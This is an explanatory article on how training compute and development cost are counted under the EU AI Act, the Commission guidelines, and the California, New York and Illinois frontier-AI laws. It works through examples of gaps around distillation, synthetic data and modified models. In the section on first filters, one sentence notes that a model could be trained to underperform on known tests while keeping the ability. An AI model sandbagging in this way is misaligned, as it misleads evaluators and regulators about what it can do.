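# How training compute and development costs are counted, and how far the counts can stand in for risk

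## What training compute and development cost measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Development cost is the money a developer spends to produce one. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used both figures, compute more often than cost, to identify the models or developers that need extra oversight. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Compute and cost are fairly easy to measure, and they serve as proxies for the damage a model could do, which is hard to measure.

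### Operations and orders of magnitude

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip used in many AI data centres. Its peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a training run. Real runs fall short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

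Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as many operations, so 10^26 is a thousand times 10^23. Ten A100 chips running at peak speed would take about a year to perform 10^23 operations. Performing 10^25 in the same time would take a thousand chips, and 10^26 would take ten thousand. An ordinary laptop would need about 300,000 years to perform 10^25, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

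Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient reference point because Meta published unusual detail about it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts its pre-training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU figure. Most developers keep such totals secret, and newer models do not always use more compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far fewer, and that these included models at the frontier of capability, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

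A count of operations can be converted roughly into dollars. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, using a 2024 rental price that they call optimistic. Their figures cover only the final large run, leaving out salaries, experiments and later training. The number of operations that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years, so a limit in dollars and a limit in operations that match today will not match for long.

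### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable models of its time. Developers produce it in stages that overlap and repeat.

Researchers train many smaller models to compare data, designs and training methods before they commit to a large run, and most of these models are not developed further. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much this can cost. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimated that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. At Heim and Koessler's price, that sum would pay for more than eighty runs of 10^26 operations. The comparison is crude,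 since their price is optimistic and some of the money went towards models not yet released. Still, if most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations each, the runs that produced them probably account for a modest part of the spending. Anthropic's compute spending is also growing fast. It was $433 million in the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

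The developer also has to assemble data. Collecting and filtering text takes some computation, while paying people to write or label examples takes a lot of money and almost no computation. Synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model produces, takes a lot of computation and little money. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that a developer can therefore change the mix of data to make a project cheap but heavy in computation, or expensive but light in it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, reports that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a model known for its heavy use of such data, came to about 25% of the pre-training compute budget.

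Pre-training comes next and is usually the longest run. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct tokens more likely. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, this stage took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI.

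A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training then shapes what it can and will do. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, is scored on them, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model that also needs training.

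Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training a model and running it. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, for example to answer a customer. But in reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts, and producing those attempts is also inference. This can take far more compute than the rest of training. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues.

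Post-training's share of total training compute has risen quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, with 14% the highest share they knew of for a large model. In 2025 Erben and colleagues put post-training at roughly 20% of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI estimated the same year that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and expected it could soon make up most of the total.

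Some post-training is meant to make the model safer, such as fine-tuning it to refuse criminal requests. Developers also test models for dangerous abilities and study how the models work internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, one of which is the allocation of compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), all these kinds of safety work together used 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in one week of July 2026.

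Many released models are made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The 3% accurately describes the student's own training run, but it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, on which the student depended, and to produce the teacher's outputs.

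After release, inference compute grows with every user. Developers connect the model to tools such as web search or a programming environment, which can make it more capable without further training. They also keep updating it, and other companies fine-tune it for their own purposes, so it may be hard to say when training ended.

### Why more compute has meant more capable models

Extra compute allows a larger model, more training data, or both. Researchers have found that as compute grows, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in regular ways called scaling laws. Erben and colleagues show that across 231 language models, larger training runs tended to have lower loss. Lower loss has tended to go with better results on practical tasks, plausibly because a model cannot predict varied text well without picking up facts, languages and some ability to follow an argument.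 Reasoning training also works better on a strong pre-trained base. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a survey page updated in late 2026, still reports that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance.

For a regulator, how early a compute estimate is available matters as much as the correlation. Some harms may be impossible to reverse once a model is in use, and a model cannot be tested before it exists. Because large training runs are expensive, developers plan them closely. They can therefore estimate the compute before training begins, from the size of the model and the amount of data, and confirm it before release.

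### From the recorded count to the risk

Estimating risk from a compute or cost count takes three inferences: from the number in the developer's records to the resources the developer used, from those resources to the model's capabilities, and from those capabilities to how much harm is likely. Heim and Koessler describe most of this chain and add loss as a step between compute and capability. They favour using training compute, but call it a very crude proxy for risk because none of the correlations is perfect.

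The record can be wrong about the resources because of a slip in measurement, but a loose counting rule does more damage. Take an imaginary project, with invented figures, in which a developer distils a released model from a larger one that it keeps to itself:

| What the developer ran | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the released model | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Post-training | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
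| Generation of synthetic data | 1 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Experiments and discarded branches | 4.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Training of the teacher | 3 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

A discarded branch is a run or experiment whose trained weights do not end up in the released model. The model is the same in every row, and only the counting rule changes. If the rule stops at post-training, the project stays below the 10^25 threshold. Adding synthetic data takes it just over, and adding the teacher model takes it to more than four times the threshold. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can also move work into whatever the rule omits, and Casper and colleagues expect developers to do so where they have a reason to look small.

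Even exact counts of compute and cost would leave a model's capability uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into its reasoning model o1 with additional training that took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. That training, along with more time per question, raised the score on a set of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed little. Pre-training loss is a similarly incomplete guide to capability because it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to figures from that post reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of general capability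 (137 against 149).

Capability is only part of risk, and even the strictest rule for counting compute or cost doesn't measure the rest. The harm an ability leads to also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether defenders can use it too, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software is less dangerous once the software's owners have used it to fix them.

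### What a counting rule has to settle

A rule must say which operations count. It must specify whether to include post-training as well as pre-training, and whether to count operations such as multiplications by zero, which chips often perform during training although the result does not strictly need them. Published totals are hard to interpret without this information. When Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations, it was unclear to some readers whether the figure included reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relayed a clarification from McCandlish that it did.

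The total also depends on which runs and auxiliary models are included. Teacher models, reward models, models that write or filter data, small experiments and discarded branches all use compute, and some of them serve several projects. Basic research is the hardest to assign, because a method that a company develops this year may go into every model it trains afterwards.

A rule based on development cost must specify which expenses count. Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for 10^25 operations is the price of renting chips. A developer that owns its chips pays for them in another way, and one that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid but often not how much compute was used to produce them. Salaries, payments to people who write training data, and safety testing may each be included or left out. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour and hardware purchases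 from their definition of development.

Counts also depend on whose spending is included, and over what period. Two companies may build a model together, or one may start from a model that another has given away. A developer could even publish its own half-finished model, then resume training it as a free resource and count only the later spending. Updates after the original training run raise the same problem, because each may be small but together they add up to a good deal of training, some of it by firms that had no part in the original run.

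## What the laws tell developers to count

The EU AI Act and three US state laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and all four leave developers to calculate the total themselves. The European Commission has published detailed guidance on what to count. The California, New York and Illinois laws each cover this in a single sentence, which is almost identical in all three. The US federal government has had two compute thresholds and has withdrawn both.

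| Text | Threshold | Unit | Phases named | Upstream models | Who adds up the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) and Recital 111 | 10^25 | Floating-point operations | Pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, as examples | Not mentioned | The provider |
| Commission guidelines on the 10^25 threshold | 10^25 | Floating-point operations at any precision | Everything that contributes to capabilities, with listed exceptions | Reused weights count; training of teachers and reward models does not | The provider, before pre-training and then throughout the model's life |
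| Commission guidelines on what is a general-purpose model | 10^23, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Floating-point operations | Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates | No separate rule | The provider |
| Commission guidelines on modified models | One third of the original model's compute | Floating-point operations | The modification | The original model sets the threshold | The company modifying the model |
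| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | A "preceding foundation model" counts; no others mentioned | The developer |

### The EU threshold of 10^25

The duties in the AI Act fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training but does not define it. Under Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, this total includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples, but no complete list. A recital can guide a court's reading of a law but creates no duties.

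The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from the broad rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts. So does compute used to generate synthetic data that the public cannot access, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that merges existing models or starts from one must also add the compute used to train them.

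The Commission then lists what providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses)
- research that helps the model only through lessons that people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data
- training the teacher model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
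- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

It makes the first exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. It gives no reason for leaving out teacher and reward models, although both can contribute a good deal to what the finished model can do.

Under these rules, pre-training, post-training and synthetic data in the imaginary distillation project come to 1.05 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The rules exclude the teacher's 3 × 10^25 operations and most of the experiments. If the developer published the synthetic data, the compute used to generate it would apparently be excluded too, and the total for the same model would fall to 9.5 × 10^24.

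How distillation is counted also depends on how the student starts. If it starts with random weights, none of its teacher's training compute counts toward its total. But developers sometimes make a student by cutting parts out of the teacher and training what remains on the teacher's outputs. That student starts from existing weights, so under the wording of the guidelines the teacher's training compute counts in full. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) goes further and treats smaller variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose models too. The guidelines give this some support. They treat a provider's further work on a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model, and they mention distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. But they do not settle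 whether a student with its own pre-training run is a new model or a continuation of its teacher.

Data filtering is another gap in the rules. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 operations to run a language model over trillions of words of web text and pick out the most useful pages. Training that filter probably falls under the exception for auxiliary models. Running it improves the finished model, so the general rule seems to include it. But running it generates no data and updates no parameters, and the Commission lists it as neither included nor excluded.

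### The lower threshold of 10^23

The Commission also uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its indicator is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, the consultation working paper had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because universities and non-profit groups had built several of its reference models below 10^23 purely for research.

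A model can meet this test without being general-purpose. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations only to turn speech into text meets it but can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model below the threshold may still be general-purpose if it is unusually capable.

The two EU thresholds use different counts. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it also counts compute used for other work that improves the model, such as generating synthetic data. A small model trained on a large amount of private synthetic data could therefore have two correct totals, one for each threshold.

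### Estimates and notification

Providers may estimate their compute by any method, as long as they record their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The European Commission describes two methods. The hardware-based estimate multiplies chip time by peak speed and utilisation. In the Commission's example, 200,000 hours on A100 chips at half of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second comes to about 10^23 operations. The parameter-based estimate, which the guidelines call architecture-based, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

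The margin of error matters most near the threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the 30% margin. The guidelines have no rule for a provider whose careful estimate is below 10^25 but whose real total turns out to be above it.

The provider should make its first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. In the notification, the provider gives the total to two significant figures and explains how it reached that figure.

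The provider can argue at the same time that, despite its training compute, its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should not be classified with them. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not exempt a model because of its safety measures, since in its view a model that needs them still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

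It is less clear whether training after release counts. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, then spends another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning six months later. The Commission treats a provider's later work as part of the same model, so the total appears to become 1.1 × 10^25. But Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, and the provider could argue that the later training doesn't count because the model had already been deployed.

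### The one-third rule for modified models

Companies often adapt models that others have released. The Commission regards such a company as a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the limit is 10^24. For Llama 3 405B it is nearly 1.3 × 10^25, so the modification alone would have to exceed the Act's main threshold.

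A company that becomes a provider in this way normally has to document only its own changes. If the original was a model with systemic risk (the Act's term for the class that the 10^25 threshold is meant to identify), the modified model is presumed to belong to that class too, and the company takes on its heavier duties, including notification. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet the test, which it described as mainly forward-looking.

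The Commission added a fallback for companies that don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it becomes a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The fallback can be much stricter than the rule it replaces, so a company's legal position can depend on whether another developer is willing to publish its compute total. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model as large as Llama 3 405B is well below the limit if it knows the original total, but exceeds the limit and becomes a provider if it doesn't. The gap between the two limits is widest when the original model's total is just short of 10^25. If that total is 9 × 10^24, the limit is 3 × 10^24 for a company that knows the figure and ninety times lower for one that doesn't.

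A modified model can also cross 10^25 operations without anyone clearly having to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The second company used less than a third of the original compute, so the one-third rule does not make it a provider, and the first company did not do the training that took the model past the threshold. The Commission could still step in, because the rule is only indicative, but the guidelines do not say who must report the model.

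Repeated modification causes a similar difficulty. If one company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, a second adds 9 × 10^23, and a third adds 1.1 × 10^24, the third company's addition equals 37% of the first model's compute but 28% of the compute behind the version it started from. The guidelines do not specify which of these two models is the "original model".

### What changed in the EU in 2026

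The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. The amendments did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments, *EU AI Act News* (2026), mentions no change to the compute threshold.

It is less clear whether the Commission also revised its guidelines in 2026, but the 10^23 figure is unchanged. Mayer Brown gives two publication dates for them that year, 28 April and 18 July. The second may be an error, since it is exactly a year after the date on the 2025 text.

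The Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold itself, through a delegated act (secondary legislation that the AI Act empowers it to adopt). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and lowered the priority of further work on the criteria for systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a dispute over a model's compute total can now lead to a large fine.

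### The sentence that three US states share

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. *California SB 53 September 2025*, the entry in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, shows that this total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer makes to an existing foundation model.

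Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliated companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported soon after the law passed that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

New York adopted the same wording only after replacing its first version. That version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum compute cost. It also covered any model distilled from such a frontier model if the distilled model's final training run cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations it used. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor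 Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's compute threshold, its sentence on what to count and its revenue limit, but has no provision on distillation. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

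Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it also has thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and takes effect on the same day as New York's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the engrossed bill (the text as passed by one chamber), has the same sentence on what to count as California's law.

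None of the three laws requires developers to publish their compute total in the transparency reports they issue with new models. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that calculates its total as below 10^26 operations does not have to hire one, so no auditor would find a mistake in its count.

### Cases the state laws leave open

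The shared sentence rules out counting pre-training alone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as cumulative across the first training run and later changes. It is unclear whether developers must count anything beyond the phases the sentence names. The sentence requires the total to "include" those phases, which may make them a minimum or the whole list.

Synthetic data is the most obvious omission. If every figure in the imaginary distillation project were ten times larger, pre-training and post-training would come to 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the states' threshold. Generating the synthetic data would add 10^25 and take the total over. A regulator could argue that the data existed only for the training run, so the computing used to make it was "for" that run. The developer could answer that the legislature listed four things and left out synthetic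 data, even though Recital 111 had mentioned it a year earlier. Counting the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations would put the project far over the threshold, but none of the three laws mentions teachers, and the removal of New York's distillation clause suggests that its legislature did not mean to cover them.

The sentence lists reinforcement learning but does not specify which parts of it count. A developer might use 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model, then 3 × 10^25 to have the model attempt tasks and 10^25 to update its parameters from the scores. Pre-training and the updates total 8 × 10^25, and including the attempts raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Including them seems the more natural reading, since the model could not have learned without them. It is much more doubtful whether the compute for training and running a separate reward model counts.

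The phrase "original training run" leaves unclear whether developers must count training that they later discard. Suppose a run reaches 5 × 10^25 operations before engineers find a fault, return to a version saved at 3 × 10^25, and train that version for another 6 × 10^25. The released weights took 9 × 10^25 operations to produce, but the chips performed 1.1 × 10^26. The state laws could support either figure. In the EU, developers would probably not count the 2 × 10^25 discarded operations, because those contributed nothing to the model.

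Small updates can add up in the same way. If every update counted, a model released at 9 × 10^25 operations would pass the threshold with its eleventh update of 10^24. The laws list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other material modifications", but no law defines "material", so a developer might argue that no single update was large enough to matter.

The three states use different wording to define whose compute makes a company a frontier developer. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another modifies it using another 2 × 10^25, bringing the model's total above the 10^26 threshold. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and neither company has used that much. Illinois omits those words and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing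 power that meets the technical specifications". That could mean the company's own compute or the model's total. If it means the total, the company that modified the model is covered.

The laws also differ on joint projects. New York and Illinois define a person to include a group "acting in concert", so two companies that each supply half the compute for one model might together count as a single developer. California's list of definitions doesn't include "person". In the EU, when a consortium builds a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, but the European Commission decides case by case.

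The states count both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones. If a developer did part of a training run in integer arithmetic, that part would count in full in California, but the developer could argue that it should not count under the AI Act.

### Who can fill the gaps

New York has the most direct means of doing so, because its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that may make rules to implement the act. Those rules could presumably cover counting. California's legislature chose to keep more control. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025).

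California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The text in AGORA directs it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These aims may conflict with a fuller count, which would include more of the work behind a model but would be harder to predict and harder for outsiders to check.

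In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list which companies the law should cover among the first design choices California faces. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and they note that SB 53 has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. All three laws use the same counting sentence, so any interpretation California adopts is likely to influence the other two states, although it would not bind them.

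### Federal thresholds, withdrawn and not replaced

The states' figure and unit come from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not list the phases of training that counted. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

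That same month, shortly before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of some model weights. It again used a threshold of 10^26 operations, this time to identify closed models whose weights would need an export licence. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

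Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models set no compute figure. The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed that September covers a company because its executives signed it, regardless of how much compute its models took to train. The accord commits the companies to internal controls and independent audits, but it is voluntary and contains no detailed technical standards, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

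## The case for a simple count as a first filter

Many of these gaps matter less if crossing a threshold only means that a model gets a closer look. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to pick out the few models that might cause large-scale harm. The developer and the regulator would then examine those models in detail, and their findings, not the compute total, would determine which safeguards each model needs.

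Tests of what a model can do track risk more closely than compute does, but they take a lot of work, experts disagree about how to run them, and nobody can run them before the model exists. A developer could also train its model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability it measures. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude metric such as compute should trigger fairly cheap duties that regulators can lift later, while costly or permanent duties need a better metric. Under their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold would notify the regulator, assess the model's risks and guard its weights against theft. If the assessment found little danger, the developer could relax its security.

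Compute suits this first step partly because developers know the figure early. Outsiders can also check it, since a company that rents out chips can see roughly how much computation a customer has used without seeing the model's design or training data. A compute threshold that costs millions of dollars to reach also exempts most universities and small firms.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer that trains with less of it generally gets a weaker and so less dangerous model. This holds when the developer actually uses less compute, but not when it moves work into activities that the counting rule omits. So even a first filter depends partly on what the rule includes.

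Regulators in other fields already use filters like this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. Users are easy to count, and their number helps the regulator decide where to look first, though it doesn't measure how much harm a platform does.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler did not think the exact method of measurement was critical, because compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and an error of a factor of two equalled only six months of growth. They also recommended counting pre-training alone, since scaling laws described pre-training compute, fine-tuning added very little to the total, and measuring every fine-tuned version again would have burdened many companies. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase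 in training compute would. They proposed allowing for this when setting the threshold, possibly with a safety margin of about a factor of ten, rather than changing the count.

The point about fine-tuning is weaker now because reinforcement learning takes a substantial and growing share of training compute. Heim later co-wrote a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Erben and colleagues) that counts post-training compute.

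### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

For the details of measurement, Heim and Koessler refer to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents large AI developers. In its *Issue Brief*, the Forum attributes its principles to "expert consensus", which Erben and colleagues describe more narrowly as a consensus among several leading developers. Compute thresholds are most likely to cover these companies, and most of the exclusions they propose would make their totals smaller, which is a reason to examine the argument for each exclusion.

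There is a good argument for leaving repeated calculations out of the count. During training, a model first makes its predictions (the forward pass), and the software then works backwards through the model to adjust its parameters, using intermediate results from the forward pass. A developer short of memory can discard those results and recalculate them when needed. The Forum would not count the repeats, because they save memory without making the model more capable. The forward pass takes about a third of the operations in training, so repeating all of it would raise a total of 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. That would put the developer over the EU threshold, while a developer with enough memory could train the same model and stay below it.

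The Forum's argument for leaving out discarded branches is weaker. It says that information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". But developers run experiments to find out how to train the final model, and what they learn affects how good it is, even though it contains none of the discarded weights. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches, arguing that experiments advance the whole field, much as earlier published research does. That argument is less convincing when a company keeps its results secret.

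Other parts of the advice are mostly about saving effort. Developers could leave out minor operations if this changes the total by less than 5%. If several versions of one foundation model each exceeded a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in each period, for example every six months. Models that a developer trains separately and then trains further as a single model would count together, but a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter would not, even if customers always use them together.

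The brief is simple partly because it has no principle for the hardest cases, such as synthetic data, teacher models and reward models. The Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities, and sees compute as a stand-in until those are ready.

### Three rules for an EU count

Erben and colleagues build on the Forum's advice and propose three rules for counting compute under the AI Act.

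The first covers which computation to count. Developers would count any computation that directly updates the final model's weights, and any that produces training inputs which depend on the model's current state. When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, for example, the moves it generated depended on how well it played at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different model, so the computation behind them counts. Developers would not count computation used to generate data that any model could learn from. The authors acknowledge that this exclusion fits poorly with Recital 111, which counts synthetic data. They chose a general test over a list of techniques because a list would soon be out of date, and they say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

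Under the second rule, a developer would report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate. The regulator would compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. In the study's data, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and with a gap of that size the geometric mean is within 20% of both estimates.

However, the study is inconsistent about which mean to use. The main text specifies the geometric mean, but the annex of model guidance specifies the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. If a developer's estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below it.

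The third rule would reduce paperwork by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor items that together took less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked about a particular one. Some training steps are far smaller than that. Erben and colleagues calculate that the stage in which the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for training the original model. Including a step of that size would not noticeably change the total.

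The allowance for leaving out minor items is generous at its limit, though. A project that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations could leave 19% of them untracked and report 9.7 × 10^24. The developer also needs at least a rough idea of how large the minor items are before it can certify that they total less than 20%, so the rule saves less work than it seems to.

### How much error a threshold can absorb

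Erben and colleagues defend these tolerances by pointing out that compute thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten. In their example, an error doubles the count for a training run from 2 × 10^25 operations to 4 × 10^25. With either count, the model is above the EU threshold and below the American states' threshold.

For example, the simple formula puts the pre-training of Llama 3 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation, which allows for the very long texts in part of its training, gives 4.06 × 10^25. A regulator doesn't need to choose between them, because the model would fall between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds even if the true total were half or double the simple estimate.

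The argument fails close to a threshold. If a model used 1.4 × 10^25 operations and its developer underestimated by a factor of two, the developer would arrive at 7 × 10^24 and not notify the Commission. The same kind of error could change the outcome for any model between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Between thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26, only models from 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 are safe from an error of this size in both directions, and they cover less than half of the distance on a logarithmic scale. The 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines leaves doubt only about reported totals between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. But some developers will plan their training to finish just under the threshold, so this range may contain more models than one would expect by chance.

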